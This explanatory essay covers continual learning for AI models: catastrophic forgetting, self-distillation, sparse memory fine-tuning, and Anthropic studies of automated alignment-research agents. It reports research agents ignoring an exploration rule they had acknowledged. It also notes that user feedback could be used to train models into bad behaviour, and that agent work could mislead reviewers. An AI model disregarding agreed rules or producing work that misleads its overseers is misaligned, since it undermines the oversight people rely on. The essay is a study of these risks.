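Jain wrote in 2025 that most other providers released a new model only every few months. Cursor's named versions came out about as often. It announced the first Composer on 29 October 2025 and added Composer 1.5 and Composer 2 within six months. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) dates the fourth version to 18 May 2026. The average gap between versions was 67 days, long enough for more than 300 five-hour cycles.

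A lesson can take longer than the gap between releases to reach a released model, because the developer has to stop collecting data before training and testing each new version. If releases come 67 days apart and the last 30 days before each one go to training and testing, a lesson takes 30 days at best, 97 at worst and about 64 on average. An agent that does the same job every week would repeat its mistake about nine times in 64 days, unless a written note prevented it.

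The improvement between two releases does not measure learning from use alone, because releases also differ in other ways. Composer 1.5 used over 20 times as much reinforcement learning as the first version. Composer 2 added further training on large amounts of text and code, starting from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Composer 2.5 was trained on 25 times as many artificial practice tasks as Composer 2.

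In August 2026, Cursor (2026) announced that it had become part of SpaceX and described Grok 4.6, released that week, as an early look at what the two could build together. Cursor expected the much larger computing capacity to produce stronger models at lower cost. The added capacity, too, could make later versions better without any contribution from users' experience.

### Why new training erases old abilities

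Frequent updates risk catastrophic forgetting, in which new training can damage earlier abilities because the same weights contribute to many of them. Suppose a toy model has three weights, each equal to 5. It answers an old question by adding the first two, which gives the correct answer of 10. It answers a new question by adding the last two, which also gives 10, but the correct answer is 4.

Training on the new question lowers the last two weights equally, from 5 to 2. The new answer is now correct, but the old one has fallen to 7, which is wrong. Lowering only the third weight, to −1, would have made both answers correct. Training did not favour that solution because the new data did not include the old question.

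The toy model also helps to explain the usual remedies, which IBM lists in an article on AI memory. A developer can replay old material so that training corrects any damage to the first answer, penalise changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, such as the second weight here, or add new weights for the new task and leave the old ones alone. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a popular method of the last kind, which Transformer compares to putting sticky notes in a cookbook. It works for small changes, but a change as large as turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take too many notes.

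Replay works too, but it takes more compute as experience accumulates, because there is more old material to rehearse. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) also points out that a modern model goes through several rounds of training. A developer would have to choose material that preserves what the model learned in each round.

A small amount of ordinary training can cause severe forgetting. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, to imitate good answers to chemistry questions. Its chemistry score rose from 32.1 to 66.2, but its score for following instructions, such as using a required format, fell from 74.3 to 35.3.

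### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Shenfeld and colleagues tested a method that changes the weights more gently. A model can often do a task when it has an example in its context, even if it cannot do the task unaided. The method uses the model with the example as a teacher for the same model without it, to try to make the example unnecessary.

A training step works as follows. The student receives a question and writes an answer. The teacher receives the same question with an expert's answer as a demonstration, and calculates how probable each next token would be at every point in the student's answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. The difference at each point is:

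D = Σ P(v) × log(P(v) ÷ Q(v))

P(v) is the student's probability for token v, Q(v) is the teacher's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero when P and Q are identical. In theory, this is the formula to use, but Shenfeld and colleagues report that swapping P and Q worked best in practice.

The teacher has to improve as well, or the student will stop gaining. Using the latest student as the teacher made training unstable, while a teacher that never changed gave worse results. They therefore let the teacher's weights φ follow the student's weights θ slowly:

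new φ = αθ + (1 − α)φ

They tried values of α between 0.01 and 0.05, so the teacher moved at most 5% of the way towards the student at each step.

The student learns from its own answers, so the corrections address mistakes it actually makes. Ordinary imitation trains the model towards an expert's exact words, which the model might seldom have chosen. On a test of using software tools, a model trained by ordinary imitation produced outputs nearly twice as far from the original model's as the teacher's were (1.26 against 0.68 on a scale based on D). The teacher still solved every task when given a demonstration, while the model without one solved 42%.

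*Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical study of related methods, gives an example of how small a correction can be. At one step, the teacher gave the right choice a probability of 4.9%. A hint raised this to 17.2%, with a fixed limit on the total change. The other choices kept their odds relative to one another, and each lost only about 13% of its previous probability, so most of the model's previous behavior remained intact.

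Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 separately on each of three skills. The last column shows the average score on six tests of general abilities, such as common sense, factual knowledge and programming.

| Skill | Training | Score on the new skill | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | None | 32.1 | 65.5 |
| | Ordinary imitation | 66.2 | 53.4 |
| | Self-distillation | 70.2 | 64.5 |
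| Use of software tools | None | 42.9 | 65.5 |
| | Ordinary imitation | 63.2 | 56.0 |
| | Self-distillation | 70.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | None | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| | Ordinary imitation | 35.5 | 60.2 |
| | Self-distillation | 40.2 | 65.4 |

Self-distillation taught each skill better than ordinary imitation and caused much less forgetting, but the averages understate some losses. After the chemistry training, the score for following instructions was still 7.5 points below its original level, but gains in programming and common sense partly offset this in the average. When one model learned all three skills in turn, self-distillation largely preserved the earlier ones, whereas with ordinary imitation the score on each skill dropped as soon as training on the next one began.

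The method could also add facts. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, which the model could not have known about. After self-distillation, the model answered 89% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary imitation and 9% after training on the articles alone. The unchanged model answered 91% fully correctly when given the right article each time. For facts like these, a written memory works at least as well as changing the weights if it always finds the right page, but real searches don't always find it.

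The method took about 2.5 times as much computing and four times as long as ordinary imitation. With a 3-billion-weight model, it did worse than imitation on the chemistry questions, because the small model could not learn enough from a demonstration in its context. It beat imitation by four points at 7 billion weights and by seven at 14 billion. The student sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text...", even when it had no text, until the researchers stopped training on the first few tokens of each answer.

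The lessons also came from good demonstrations, some written by the stronger model GPT-4o. An agent at work collects failed attempts, vague complaints and successes that were partly luck. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from such material to future work.

### Sparse memory fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues reduced forgetting by choosing which weights to change. They built a language model with 1.3 billion weights and replaced one of its middle layers with a memory of a million slots, each holding 1,024 numbers. For each token, the model looks up a few slots that match what it is processing and combines their contents. These numbers are weights that the developer can train, but any one piece of text uses only a few of the slots.

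Some slots serve many purposes, such as grammar, and changing them would cause damage elsewhere. The method therefore looks for slots that the new material uses heavily and ordinary text uses rarely. It scores each slot with a formula that search engines use to find distinctive words:

score = share of lookups in the new material × log((B + 1) ÷ (b + 1))

B is the number of batches of ordinary text in a comparison set (Lin and colleagues used 1,000), and b is the number of those that use the slot. Suppose one slot receives 2% of the lookups in the new material and is used in 900 of the ordinary batches, while another receives 0.5% and is used in 9. The second slot scores about 11 times as high, so it is the better place to store the new fact.

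Training then changes only the slots with the highest scores. In the first test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, from many paraphrases of each. At most 500 of the million slots changed at each step. One fact was that the cat in the TV series *Rising Damp* was named Vienna. The question about the cat and its paraphrases had 169 slots in common, but training 25 was enough for the model to answer correctly.

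The researchers measured forgetting with a separate set of general questions. Scores fell by 89% when training changed all the weights, 71% with LoRA, and 11% with the sparse method, which learned the new facts at least as well. In another test, the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages. The best versions of all three methods answered the related questions about equally well, but the sparse method again forgot much less.

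Lin and colleagues used a different training algorithm for the sparse method than for the other two, which could have given it an unfair advantage. When they used the same algorithm for all three, the sparse method still caused less forgetting, though the difference was smaller. Training every slot that the new material used, instead of only a selection of them, made the model forget more without learning more.

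The best way to select the slots remains an open question. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) compares the search-engine formula with a score meant to find slots tied to surprising information. A larger limitation is that Lin and colleagues' two tests both concern facts, which an agent can often look up in a document. They hope the approach will extend to skills such as coding, where a lookup is less likely to help, but have not tested this. A skill may also depend on so many weights that changing a few slots cannot improve it much.

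### Larger models and the predictions for 2026

These experiments used small models. The largest in Shenfeld and colleagues' tests had 14 billion weights, while Cursor trained Composer 2.5 from a model with about a trillion. That training included a method closely related to self-distillation. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, if the agent tried to use a tool that did not exist, the software inserted a hint listing the available tools. The model with the hint served as the teacher for that step, and training moved the model's predictions without the hint towards the teacher's.

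This matters because a final reward gives little information about a single error among hundreds of correct actions, whereas the hint puts the correction exactly where the error occurred. Cursor's work also shows that developers can use this kind of teaching on a very large model. But Cursor used it before release, alongside several other methods, and did not publish its separate effect or a measure of forgetting, so the work does not test whether such a model can keep learning safely from its users.

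Google researchers have instead designed models whose weights change during use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on the prospects for such methods, describes two of these models, Titans and Hope. Titans has an extra memory module whose weights change in response to surprising input. Hope goes further and updates different parts of the model at different speeds, so that some adapt quickly while others preserve older knowledge. In one test, a version of Hope learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With three levels of memory, it nearly matched its results from learning one language alone.

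The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, and the largest built entirely on the Hope design had 1.3 billion. Serving such models would be expensive if each user's copy had different weights, because it is much cheaper to process many users' requests with the same weights. Bing Liu, who studies continual learning at the University of Illinois Chicago, told the publication Transformer that the approach behind Hope was not a breakthrough and probably just made models forget a little less.

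Some people at the AI company Anthropic were more optimistic. In August 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In January 2026, Transformer reported that the weights of leading models were still frozen after release.

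Events in 2026 fit Amodei's cautious statement better than Douglas's prediction. Self-distillation reduced forgetting considerably, and Cursor updated a working product several times a day. But Cursor's system learned from large batches of feedback on one kind of work, and the best tests of forgetting used small models and short sequences of tasks. Neither produced a general model that learns a new job while doing it and keeps its other abilities. Douglas did not define "satisfying", so someone who counts written memory as continual learning could judge his prediction more favorably.

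### Weights or a longer context

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that what a model learns in use has to be put into its weights. AI companies hope to produce general skills by training models on millions of tasks that a computer can check and repeat, such as fixing a program. Patel doubts that this will be enough for work such as winning a court case or building a business. In such work, nobody can run the same situation a thousand times, the result may take years to appear, and the information needed to do the work well comes mainly from doing it.

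He also considers the current arrangement wasteful. By his estimate, a leading company uses 30–50% of its computing to serve users, and almost none of that work improves the model. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who studies more and more cases but never gets an internship.

The opposing view is that a long context could replace updates to the weights. Patel gives a fair summary of this view: if a new employee needs six months to become productive, perhaps a model could keep those six months in its context. Training would then only have to make the model good at learning within a session. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects larger systems to become indistinguishable from human learners without a special solution. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes a weaker claim, that models could transform the world even if they never learned continually. This could be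 true even if Patel is right about how experience has to be stored.

An agent that reads and writes 200,000 tokens a day would process 25 million in six months, or 125 working days. In early 2026, several leading models could hold one or two million tokens in context. Contexts may grow, and summaries can shorten the record, though they lose some detail. Patel adds that models tend to perform worse with very long contexts. He cites Amodei's explanation that this can happen when a company trains a model on shorter contexts than it later offers users.

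The case for putting experience into the weights is stronger when the experience comes from many users. Notes of only 1,000 tokens from each of a million users would total a billion tokens. Search can find a few relevant notes, but it cannot easily combine thousands of small signals that matter only together, such as which suggestions programmers reject. Cursor's Tab model learned from signals like these through updates to its weights.

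One difficulty with Patel's argument is that the scarce experience he considers most valuable is also the hardest to put into the weights. He says models learn from training data one-millionth as efficiently as people do. If that is right, training on one court case would hardly change the weights in a useful way, though a model could learn a good deal from reading about the case in its context.

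Self-distillation could help, because it turns what the model learns quickly in its context into a training signal for its weights. It is uncertain whether this would work with a handful of real cases, since the medical test alone used about 20,000 examples. Until it does, details specific to one company can stay in written memory, while repeated experience from many users can go into the weights.

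### Testing a model that keeps changing

A safety evaluation applies only to the weights that the evaluators tested. Further training can change behaviour unrelated to the new material. In the chemistry example, it damaged the model's ability to follow instructions, and it could also weaken a model's refusal to help with a crime. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore" for models that keep learning, according to Transformer.

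Learning from users also gives outsiders some influence over the weights. If a model changed in response to every piece of feedback, people could deliberately train it to behave badly. Harm can also occur without bad intentions. Composer learned its tricks from users who were simply trying to get their code written.

Cursor tests each version of Composer before release, but Jackson and colleagues describe these tests as a check for regressions, including on Cursor's own coding benchmark, and do not describe a full safety evaluation every five hours. Quick checks and close monitoring may be reasonable for a coding assistant. A developer whose model might help someone carry out a cyberattack would also need to test for dangerous abilities, which can take expert testers days or weeks.

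Testing lengthens the interval even if training is fast. In the 64-job example, suppose the developer still trains new versions on the experience up to jobs 16, 32 and 48, but testing delays each release by 8 jobs. The total cost rises from 32.4 to 38.1. The first delay adds the most cost because the model does eight more jobs at the full starting cost. Testing the first update faster would therefore save more than testing the later ones faster.

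A developer could run short automatic tests on every update and keep the full evaluation for larger changes, but small changes can add up. Suppose each update reduces a model's reliability at refusing dangerous requests by 0.1%, too little for a short test to detect. At one update every five hours, the 144 updates in 30 days would together reduce that reliability by about 13%. Comparing each version only with the previous one would not reveal this decline. The developer would have to compare each version with a fixed earlier version that has passed the full evaluation, and return to that version if the difference became too large.

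Separate weights for each customer would multiply the work of testing, because a model could pass a test with one customer's weights and fail it with another's. Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI models at IBM, told IBM's own publication that people trust models partly because their weights stay the same: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." Written memory can change behaviour too, so models with fixed weights still need testing. But if a note causes harm, the developer can delete it and still have the weights it originally tested. Removing one lesson from updated weights may mean going back to an older version and losing everything learned since.

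## AI research agents and whether their experience accumulates

A research project usually takes an AI agent many sessions, so an agent with fixed weights can build on its earlier experiments only if a record of them survives. In two Anthropic studies, teams of agents kept such records while working for days on problems in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

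### Five agents on one problem

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to correct a fault in a small language model. They studied ten faults, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception, and giving in to disguised requests for harmful help.

Four agents began each run by surveying the literature. Five others, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent read the survey and the results so far, chose a training method, and described the method in a short paper before it had any results. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests, and the score and a copy of the code went onto a forum that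 all five agents could read. The agent then started its next attempt in a fresh session.

Like the normalized gain, the score on each test is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieves, measured here from the untrained model's result. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. Shares of 90%, 40% and 10% give an overall score of 33%, compared with an ordinary average of 47%. A single share of zero makes the overall score zero, so an agent has to improve the model on every test.

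The winning methods beat the untrained model on all ten faults, including on a further test the agents never saw. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities, but this check was loose. The small models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but still passed because the drops were within the margin of error.

### What passes from one attempt to the next

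A new session starts with a memory file of what the agent has tried and the resulting scores. The agent can also use the forum, a leaderboard of all methods, and the literature survey. Agents can add to the survey. During the work on sycophancy, for example, one agent added a recipe for using self-distillation to limit forgetting.

The best score rose during every run, but this would happen even if the agents learned nothing from earlier attempts. Suppose each attempt's score is a random draw from a normal distribution with an average of 20% and a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best of 10 attempts will score about 35%, the best of 50 about 42%, and the best of 150 about 46%. A graph of the best score so far would rise quickly and then flatten, like a learning curve.

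There is some evidence that the agents' progress was not just luck. Chen and colleagues report that later methods generally scored higher than earlier ones, so the typical attempt improved as well as the best one. In the work on disguised harmful requests, the agents also changed their main training method after another one did better. But an agent can copy the leading method's code and alter one part, so the next attempt builds on the best one so far. This is a real form of accumulation, though it improves the code that agents start from more than their skill as researchers.

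To test the effect of sharing, Chen and colleagues repeated the work on sycophancy without the forum and leaderboard. The best score after 150 methods fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. The comparison is unreliable because each condition had only one run, and the scores of repeated runs varied by more than this difference. In addition, agents with a ready-made literature survey but no internet access scored 29.4%, so the restricted team beat the unrestricted one by about as much as the forum and leaderboard seemed to add. Removing the memory file would have been the closest equivalent of a stateless control, but none of these runs did so.

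Longer runs suggest that the gains slow down. Chen and colleagues had twelve agents work for a week on each of two larger models, correcting ten faults at once. The best acceptable scores, on a scale that rewards improvement across all ten, were:

| Time | Model with 32 billion weights | Model with 72 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| First two hours | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| End of day 1 | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| Day 3 | 18.3 | 38.7 |
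| End of day 7 | 21.6 | 38.7 |

The agents submitted the winning method for the larger model 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 later submissions beat it. They may have run out of useful ideas, or they may have been close to the best score the rules allowed. One method for the smaller model scored 48.0, but the evaluator rejected it because it made the model too likely to refuse harmless requests.

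Each of the shorter runs also began with a new survey and its own leaderboard. The study therefore tests whether experience accumulates within one project, but not whether an agent that has spent two days on sycophancy would do better work on deception afterwards.

### Agents that share their findings

In the earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine parallel Claude Opus 4.6 agents share findings and code. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of adjusting four existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a total of 800 hours.

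The agents did best when each began with a different research direction, such as examining the model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that agents without assigned directions soon settled on similar ideas and scored almost three times the human result, which would be a little under 0.69. Sharing can therefore reduce the variety of a team's ideas. But when Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas, the agents still converged on one family of methods. The extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts, and the agents scored no higher than those that had chosen their own starting points.

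Neither study gives a reliable estimate of what sharing adds. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) tests sharing more directly, on KernelBench tasks, in which agents write code that has to run quickly on a graphics processor. Four agents worked alone, shared their experience, or shared it while also taking specialized research roles. The table shows how sharing changed the running time of the final code compared with four independent agents, so negative numbers mean faster code.

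| Model and task | Sharing | Sharing with roles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, task 1 | −9% | −10% |
| GPT-6 Astra, task 2 | −13% | −26% |
| GPT-6 Astra, task 3 | −16% | −27% |
| GPT-6 Astra, task 4 | −1% | −2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, task 1 | +31% | −12% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, task 2 | +13% | −25% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, task 4 | −11% | −20% |

Luna failed task 3 in every condition. Sharing alone helped Astra every time but made Luna worse on two of three tasks, much as written memory helped some models and harmed others. Adding roles to sharing gave the best result in all seven cases. No team had roles without sharing, so the comparison does not show whether the roles made the shared experience useful or would have helped by themselves.

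Agents can also build on finished papers. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), agents with access to an archive of their own earlier papers reused and combined techniques from them without being told to. One agent produced a second version of a prompting method from an earlier paper. However, reuse alone does not make the next result better.

A team's findings may also apply only to the problem it worked on. The best method from Wen and colleagues' agents scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on programming. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

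### Comparisons with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year of experience in AI safety research. Each person had up to eight hours per idea and worked on one of seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the people closed 20%.

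The people, however, never saw a score. They submitted a written proposal, and the research team carried it out without letting them revise it. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Because only the agents could learn from results, the comparison provides little evidence about which group learns faster. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, so those ideas were easy to beat. The paper acknowledges the difference between the groups by calling the human methods "one-shot", but the opening summary of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits this qualification.

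RE-Bench, an older benchmark that the research organization METR published in 2024, compared agents and human experts more evenly by giving both the same seven problems in machine-learning engineering under time limits. The agents did better when time was short, but the people overtook them under longer limits. One plausible reason is that the people kept learning about the problem as they worked, while the agents of that time soon stopped making progress.

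The newer agents kept improving for a day or more, so the earlier result no longer describes how long agents can work productively on an automatically scored problem. But neither of Anthropic's two studies directly replaces it. Wen and colleagues' human baseline came from two people adjusting existing methods, and the people in Chen and colleagues' study had no chance to improve with time.

### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

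According to an index Anthropic published in September 2026, Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. This increase does not show that Claude learned on the job as a human workforce might, because the name Claude covers a series of models with different weights. For example, the agents in Anthropic's April study ran Opus 4.6, while those in the August study ran Opus 4.8. The harnesses and the records available to the models also changed over that period. The share could also have risen because staff became more willing to hand over work that an earlier model could already do.

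Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If they tend to overrate Claude's part, the level will be too high, and if the rating model or its instructions changed, that change could account for some of the increase.

To separate these causes, the company could test every combination of the February and August models, harnesses and records on the same projects, with the results rated by people who do not know which model did the work. If the February model improved when given only the newer records, that would be evidence of accumulated experience. The published increase cannot show how much of it, if any, came from such experience.

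### Two rejected papers

The agents in Anthropic's studies always had a score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents on two questions that had no such score. The questions came from unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the structure of the personas, or characters, that language models can adopt, and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model usually receives. For each question, an agent running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and graphics processors for experiments. One of the researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the result.

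The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors thought the initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The main problem was that the agents gave up on promising ideas after small, weak tests. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. In the other project, the agent tried a few ways to detect changed data and, when they failed, concluded that no such method could work. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, the new agent used up its budget in just over two days, but its paper had most of the same weaknesses.

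Automated reviewers can give a more favourable impression. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), 39 papers by Claude Code averaged 5.45 on an automated review scale called SAR, between the averages for rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59) human papers at another AI conference. But those two averages differ by only 0.25 points, and the Claude Code papers' scores had a standard deviation of 0.70, so a typical score is weak evidence of whether a paper deserves acceptance. SAR is apparently the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which Kirgis and colleagues found the most lenient of the reviewing tools their agents used.

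Kirgis and colleagues tried to use experience from two pilot projects to supply the judgement the agents lacked. The pilot agents had committed too early, so the team told the next agents to spend a minimum time exploring. The agents acknowledged the rule and later ignored it. The team also gave the pilot logs to another model, Claude Fable 5, and asked it to improve the harness. It made sweeping changes on the basis of single examples, which was one of the faults it was supposed to correct. Kirgis and colleagues cite a similar result from the research group Epoch AI, which let leading models write down lessons from a complex board game and found that they had not improved after 30 games.

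A lack of memory does not fully explain the failures, because the agents received much of the relevant feedback while they were still working. Their automated reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running the better experiment they needed. They also gave the serious criticisms about as much weight as the many minor ones.

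Experience might still teach an agent which criticisms matter. A human researcher learns this partly by seeing which objections lead to a paper's rejection and which ones reviewers overlook. Two failed pilots contain almost no such information, and a new doctoral student would probably not learn good judgement from them either. The evidence therefore suggests that a few written lessons will not quickly fix an agent's judgement, but nobody has tested what an agent could learn from the full records of hundreds of projects, including successful ones.

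### Can agents acquire research taste?

Researchers use "taste" to mean a sense of which ideas are likely to work and which questions are worth asking. People seem to develop it by making many predictions, often without writing them down, and finding out over months or years whether they were right. An agent's session usually ends long before a project's outcome is clear. Even if agents together run far more experiments than any one person, the next instance will choose its project no better than the last unless it has access to the outcomes of earlier projects.

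Anthropic suggests in its summary of the nine-agent study that agents may not need much taste if they can try enough ideas. This works when experiments are quick. At 30 minutes each, 150 attempts take 75 hours on one machine. If each attempt took a week, the same 150 would take nearly three years.

A more direct response is to record predictions and their outcomes and learn from them. Suppose an agent gives each of ten ideas an 80% chance of success and only three succeed. A note recording this result would let the agent lower its estimates in later sessions without any change to its weights, but it would not help the agent identify which ideas will succeed. To do that, a forecaster has to learn what successful ideas have in common.

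Chen and colleagues propose training such forecasters on research outcomes, so that agents can decide what to try before running a long experiment. If one idea in 20 works and each test takes a week, finding the first success takes 20 weeks on average. A forecaster that could pick out a group in which one idea in five works would reduce this to five weeks. The agents' short papers already provide some of the necessary records, because the harness fixes their text before any results arrive. But the rules forbid claiming an outcome in these papers, so someone would have to add a numerical forecast.

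The records would have gaps. In the work on sycophancy, 98% of the methods used some form of self-distillation, so a forecaster trained on those records would have few examples of alternatives. The recorded score may also be a poor measure of what matters. When Chen and colleagues tested four of the methods for deception in open-ended conversations, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well as the winner. A forecaster trained to predict the leaderboard would have ranked the winner higher, for no clear benefit.

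New models may have better research taste than their predecessors even without any record of their predecessors' projects. According to a secondhand report by gentic.news, Anthropic found that its best model's choice of the next step in a research session beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 (Opus 4.5) and 64% in April 2026 (Mythos Preview). Because the figures come from different models, the improvement came between versions. The comparison concerns the next step in work already under way, which may need less foresight than choosing the project.

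Chen and colleagues also found that agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own, in 30 runs of each kind. The agents therefore needed no human direction to find a good method, but people had already chosen the fault and the tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that the "true question" is when machines can propose their own research directions effectively.

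Feedback on research directions is hardest to get where nobody can reliably judge the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many such tasks, and that agents' work on them could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A log of that work would record failures as successes. An agent that learned from the log would become more confident in the kind of work that had misled its reviewers, and more such records would make the problem worse.
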